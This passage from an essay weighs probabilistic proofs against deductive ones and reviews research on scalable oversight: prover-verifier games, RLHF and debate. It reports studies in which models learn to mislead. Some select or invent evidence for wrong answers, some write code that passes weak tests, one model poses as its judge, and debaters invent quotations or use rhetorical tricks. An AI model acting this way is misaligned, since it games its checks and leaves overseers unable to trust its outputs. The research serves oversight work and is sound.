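*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes a verifier who carries out every check exactly, and that the earlier analysis with a human verifier also assumed independent rounds. Asking more questions doesn't by itself make people meet these conditions. If a doctor misunderstands a drug interaction, she may accept the same bad explanation in every round.

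### Claims without a formal statement

All the methods with guarantees need an exact rule for which answers count as correct. Amit and colleagues begin their definition with such a rule, and the PCP theorem needs one to determine what counts as a certificate. Nobody has one for "this summary is fair" or "this is the best treatment for the patient". A program can't check an argument for claims like these by testing a few letters, because no one has specified how those letters would have to fit together if the claim were true.

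Translating a claim into Lean provides an exact rule for checking, but a sampling test then covers only the Lean version. A reader still has to check separately that the Lean statement matches the original claim.

The faithfulness of a reasoning trace has no accepted formal definition either. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) distinguishes proofs that an output is correct from proofs of other properties. For example, a succinct proof could show that a particular model produced a trace, but not that the trace describes how the model actually reached its answer.

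### Should mathematicians accept probabilistic proofs?

Even when a claim is exact, mathematicians don't count a random test as a proof. For example, a number that passes the Miller–Rabin test for primes still needs a deductive proof to enter the official list of the largest known primes. In *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, Fallis (2002) looked for a goal of inquiry that would explain this and found no satisfying one.

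The risk of error doesn't explain why mathematicians reject the random primality test as proof, because they accept trial division, which divides by every possible factor up to the square root and is also open to error. Fallis argues that the random test can be more reliable because it takes far fewer calculations. A stronger reason is that the random test has more chances to catch a composite number. If the number has only one factor in the range that trial division covers, a single slip at that division can make it look prime. In the random test, at least three-quarters of the numbers that the reader might draw would expose it. Suppose that a slip hides the evidence one time in 10,000. Trial division then has a one in 10,000 chance of missing that the number is composite, while the chance that 20 random rounds all miss it is less than one in a trillion, if the slips are independent.

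Deductive proofs aren't always easier to correct than random tests. Fallis cites two groups of topologists whose results contradicted each other, although nobody could find a mistake in either proof. Someone who doubts a random test can draw more numbers. A preference for deductive proofs can't be justified by the understanding they provide, since trial division is deductive and provides very little. Deductive proofs guarantee their conclusions if nobody makes a mistake, but people do make mistakes, so Fallis doubts that the guarantee brings any actual benefit. In *more on probabilistic proofs*, he wrote that results confirmed by random tests ought to appear in the *Annals of Mathematics*.

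Hamami's *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* answers him with a comparison to lotteries. Most philosophers deny that you can know your ticket will lose just because the odds against it are a million to one. But if someone can know from a random test that a number is prime, she can deduce that she didn't draw 20 misleading numbers, which seems similar to knowing that a ticket lost. This is a good reason to hesitate to call her belief "knowledge", but it doesn't show that she should be less confident than the reader of a long proof.

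*Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (Easwaran, 2009) gives the strongest reply to Fallis. A proof is transferable if a suitable expert can become convinced just by considering its steps. A published random test is not transferable, because the reader has to trust that the author chose the numbers at random.

An author who chooses which test results to print could easily mislead a reader. For example, the composite number 2047 passes the Miller–Rabin primality test with 2, 4, 8 and every further power of 2 up to 1024. If the author had drawn those ten numbers at random, a composite number would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing with all of them. Only 242 of the 2,046 smaller positive numbers give 2047 a pass, but the author needs to find only ten. The pattern is easy to spot in this list, but a dishonest author could choose a less obvious one.

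Mathematicians could agree to take the test values from a fixed list, such as successive digits of π. Easwaran objects that an author may still be able to choose which number to test. If the author's argument needs only one prime from a large set, the author can search the set for a composite number that happens to pass. The Fiat–Shamir method makes such searches much harder by deriving the list from the claim itself, but the reader must then accept a cryptographic assumption.

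Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replies that the reader can draw her own numbers and doesn't need the author's, since which numbers the author drew is a historical fact rather than a mathematical one. He adds that readers of ordinary proofs also do some of the work themselves. If a proof says "since 3/10 < 4/13", one reader may cross-multiply and another may compare decimals, and the proof still counts as transferable.

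This is a convincing answer for someone who only wants to know whether a number is prime. Easwaran had anticipated part of it, and said that a reader who draws new numbers gets new evidence instead of the author's proof. He calls such results reproducible, like experiments. What a second reader needs in order to reproduce one depends on the method:

| The check | What a second reader needs |
|---|---|
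| Cole's factors | The page and time to multiply |
| Miller–Rabin or Freivalds's test | The number or matrices, and her own coins |
| An interactive proof | A prover who will answer her questions too |
| A probabilistically checkable proof | Access to the whole document, and her own coins |
| A succinct proof | The file, and confidence in the cryptography |

The colour-blind friend's record of 20 correct answers wouldn't convince anyone else, since the two of you could have made it up. Similarly, if a company withdraws a model, later readers can't question it and may have to rely on what earlier readers reported.

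In *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, Fallis accepted that the goals of the whole community matter, but argued that transferability doesn't explain why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs completely. Easwaran had already conceded much of this. He thought insisting on transferability might improve the quality of mathematical knowledge only slightly, while accepting reproducible results could greatly increase its quantity. He also thought mathematicians would eventually have to debate which they preferred.

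## Can training or debate produce arguments that people can check?

Sampling and interactive proofs give readers new ways to check an argument. Developers can also try to change the argument itself so that people can check it, either by training the model that writes it or by having a second model point out mistakes in it. Cole made such a change by hand when he replaced Lucas's calculation, which few people could follow, with two factors that anyone can multiply.

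Training and debate are meant to help readers with limited time and knowledge recognise more of what makes a conclusion acceptable, but they may only make arguments more convincing. A model can make a wrong answer look better by writing confidently, skipping the doubtful step or inventing evidence. Training that rewards whatever readers accept rewards these tricks along with clear explanations.

### Training against a small verifier

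*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large test of one such method, run at OpenAI. The paper calls a solution legible if its reasoning is clear and easy to check. The test used school maths problems with known answers. A model rewarded only for correct answers solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

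Kirchner and colleagues then trained models with a prover–verifier game, in which the prover is a large model and the verifier, a much smaller one, scores its solutions. Each round goes as follows:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a mixture of both.
2. The prover's instructions tell it to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and a sneaky prover for incorrect ones that the verifier finds convincing.
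3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training examples. Both models then start again from their original state, so only the examples change between rounds.

The sneaky solutions teach the verifier to look for mistakes instead of a tidy layout. This can fail if the two roles develop different styles, because the verifier can then tell them apart without checking the maths. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this is why another way of rewarding the prover worked less well.

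The sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. The helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions more quickly and accurately in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the original model's, although no people took part in the training.

The legible model still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60% accuracy for the legible model and 80% for the other. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. The legible model can still be the better choice for someone who has to decide which answers to use. Suppose she can hardly follow the more accurate model's answers, and accepts 60% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, she accepts 48 correct ones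 and 8 wrong ones. If she accepts 95% of the legible model's correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones, she gets 57 correct answers and 4 wrong ones. Someone who uses every answer without checking is better off with the more accurate model.

The result comes from easy problems, and training required a known answer to each one. The method failed when the verifier was as large as the prover or only a ten-thousandth of its size. People also judged the sneaky solutions less accurately in later rounds, but that finding comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues say had design flaws, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

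Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a second model could turn the first model's working into a legible argument. Kim and Lee tried this in 2026 by training one model to solve problems, then training a translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier while keeping the same answers. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, so the rewriting lost almost no accuracy. Their version of the original game was right only 22.3% of the time, though they note that this may be partly because its prover had no room to reason before writing its proof.

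They used small, old models and did not test the translations on people. A translation is also an argument for the solver's answer rather than a report of how the solver found it, and 43% of the solver's answers were wrong. Kim and Lee's reward discourages the most convincing arguments for wrong answers, but someone would still have to test whether readers can spot the others.

### Training on approval

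Most developers have trained models on human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then favours outputs with high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes answers correct more often, or only makes people approve them more often.

In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its choice between two options. In the other, it wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. They earned more for correct judgments, and they could write their own tests for the programs. The table shows what changed after training:

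| Task and source of the reward | Outputs that evaluators approved | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general ratings of chatbots | Up 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | Up 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests | Up 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

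The outputs were correct barely more often than before. In the second row, the evaluators did worse than chance. The model had learnt to select or invent evidence for wrong answers and to build consistent arguments for them. In programming, it wrote less readable code that passed the evaluators' simple tests but failed on other inputs.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which take about 15 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Evaluators who had three minutes therefore had to rely heavily on the model's argument. They would probably have caught more mistakes with more time, but many people who use these models have similarly little time.

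Kirchner and colleagues rewarded their helpful prover only when it was both correct and convincing, whereas Wen's models could earn a reward just by being convincing. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding a prover only for convincing the verifier. The verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but people's judgments did not improve significantly in a pilot study.

Wen and colleagues used models with about seven billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a stronger model, with a weaker language model as the judge instead of people. As researchers at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini on harder maths problems, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The model had started adding comments to its solutions that were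 made to look as if the judge had written them. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained them. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

### How debate narrows a dispute

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise models that are more capable than their judges. Two models argue for different answers, and a judge decides which one wins. Because each model can win by exposing the other's mistakes, the judge may have to settle only the disputed step.

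Take the sum

17 + 42 + 8 + 63 + 25 + 31 + 54 + 19

The total is 259, but Alice claims that it is 269, and Bob objects:

1. Alice has to split her claim in two. She says that the first four numbers add up to 130 and the last four to 139. Bob disputes the 139.
2. She splits that claim into 25 + 31 = 56 and 54 + 19 = 83. Bob disputes the 83.
3. The judge adds 54 and 19, gets 73, and rules against Alice.

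The judge also has to check that each pair of subtotals adds up to the figure Alice is defending. With a million numbers, 19 splits are enough to reach a single pair, so the judge does 20 additions instead of 999,999. If Alice's total had been right, the judge would have found the final line correct whichever subtotals Bob disputed.

In the sumcheck protocol, the reader catches a lie by choosing numbers at random. Here Bob finds the lie for her, using his knowledge of the correct subtotals.

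*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how debate might work for software. One model writes a large change to a program, and a second model claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first model defends the function step by step, until they disagree only about how an outside library behaves. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company uses a different version. A person can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

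In theory, debate can settle very hard problems. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), a judge who works in polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE if the debating models have unlimited computing power. For example, to debate whether the first player can force a win from a given position in Hex, the two models can play the game, and the judge looks at the finished board to see who won. If the first player can force a win, a model that plays perfectly as first player will beat any opponent.

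But real models may not always find the best move, as debaters with unlimited computing power would. The result of a game between two poor players is weak evidence of which side the starting position favors.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes described a problem called obfuscated arguments, which had come up in debate experiments. A dishonest debater splits a claim into parts so that at least one part is false, but neither debater can tell which.

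Lucas would have been in this position, because he knew that 2^67 − 1 was composite but didn't know its factors. Suppose an opponent claimed that the number was prime, divided the possible factors, up to about 12.1 billion, into a thousand equal stretches, and said that each stretch contained no factor. Only the claim about the sixteenth stretch, which contains 193,707,721, would be false. Lucas would know that one of the claims was false, but he would have to guess which. If the judge let him challenge only one stretch, he would have a one in a thousand chance of winning.

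The opponent doesn't need to know where the factor is either. So a judge who sees an argument survive a debate can't tell whether it has no flaw or a well-hidden flaw.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras first responded with doubly efficient debate, in which an honest debater can win with a reasonable amount of computation, even against an opponent with far more. But the debaters must write out the full argument in a form that people can judge. In the software example, they must document how and why every piece of the code works. The judge still reads only part of the argument, but for many problems, writing all of it may be too much for the model.

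In their later method, prover–estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into parts, but her opponent Bob, the estimator, now gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then has to pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

In the example, Lucas could give each stretch a 99.9% chance of having no factor. His opponent doesn't know where the factor is, so she can't point to a stretch where his estimate is clearly wrong. Lucas no longer has to find the factor to defeat her.

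However, the same answer could defeat an honest prover. Suppose the number is prime and she has searched every stretch. Each probability should then be 100%, but she can show only that Bob's 99.9% is off by a tenth of a percentage point. The difference between a complete proof and a failed one is a tiny error in each of a thousand estimates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success to an honest prover only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts barely affect the conclusion. She may be able to find a stable argument for the same claim, but some true claims may not have one.

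The guarantee against dishonest provers does not depend on stability. On average, an honest estimator can win against them without using much more computation than they do. So the method may reject good arguments but is designed not to accept bad ones. An early version of the main theorem defined stability wrongly, and three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the error.

### What happens with real judges

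The theorems assume that the judge gets the final step right. Experiments test what happens when people or weaker models do the judging.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports on debates about technical subjects such as supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the participants had started with a false belief about the subject. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one statement and participants could question it, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%.

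This is good evidence that an opponent helps people correct false beliefs. But 57.6% is not far above chance, so a debate of this kind gives a reader only weak reason to believe the winner. More confident readers were right more often. In a larger group who had read debates, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75% of roughly the most confident quarter.

Language models gained less as judges. GPT-5.2 went from 84.85% to 90.40%, but Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the larger models probably knew most of the facts already. Adding judges of the same kind did not help. When copies of one model discussed their verdicts, those in the minority tended to adopt the majority's verdict, whether or not their own was right.

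A less favourable result appeared the same month in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 369 people read debates about detective stories in which one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as extra length, jargon, a fallacy or repeated emphasis on an early impression. The tricks shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

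The researchers kept only tricks that had swayed at least one language model, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary debates mislead people. Only one side used tricks in each debate, and the effects might partly cancel out if both sides did. But the tricks worked for either side, which undermines the hope that truth is easier to defend than falsehood. Training that rewards winning would therefore reward both debaters for using them.

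Kenton and colleagues trained models through debate. In maths training without a critic, a model had learnt to pose as the judge, and its accuracy had collapsed. They added a critic that received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution. The model then stopped posing as the judge, and its accuracy no longer collapsed. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for training on the known answers.

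This worked only because the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. Against a weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solution even with the limit. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, May 2026) studied when a critic helps. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles, with the weaker model of each pair as the judge. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, where the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when only the model that wrote the answer argued. It rejected correct answers about as often in both settings.

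In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge did much less checking once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Five pairs are too few to separate these causes from general ability. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so one independent objection that the judge checks may help as much as a long exchange.

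Earlier experiments also had mixed results, according to Carro and colleagues' summary. Short debates in 2022 did not help people answer hard questions about a text, but debates in 2023 and 2024 did help when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Some of that benefit may have come from the debaters' quotations, which gave the judge evidence to read, rather than from the judge getting better at checking arguments.

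### When easier checking goes with truth

Suppose that 60 of a model's 100 answers are right. Its developer trains it to write better arguments, but the answers stay the same. The training might affect a reader in either of two ways:

| | Right answers she accepts | Wrong answers she accepts | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 78% |
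| Right answers become easier to confirm | 57 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 83% |
| All answers become more convincing | 57 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 70% |

Her approval rises from 54 answers to 69 in the second row and 81 in the third. A developer who measured only approval would choose the training in the third row, which leaves her worst off. Counting the right answers she accepts would not help either, because the second and third rows differ only in how many wrong answers she accepts.

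Ease of checking and truth therefore go together when the reader rejects false arguments at least as reliably as before. If she also accepts true arguments at least as often, and the model is right at least as often, her acceptance is no weaker a sign of truth than it was. Wen's evaluators failed this test badly, while the judges in Elasky's three successful pairs passed it.

To apply the test, a developer needs arguments that are known to be false. Ordinary mistakes are not enough, because training changes which false arguments a model produces. The developer must test readers on false arguments the model writes after training, including some written to fool them. A sneaky prover can supply the deceptive ones. Rewarding Wen's models for approval also taught them to defend wrong answers, though nobody told them to.

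The test is easiest to pass when the reader's check doesn't depend on how the argument is written. For example, a reader can check a claimed factorization by multiplying the factors, however clearly or persuasively the model presents them. If the model learns to supply correct factors more often, readers who do the multiplication can confirm more of its true claims without becoming easier to fool.
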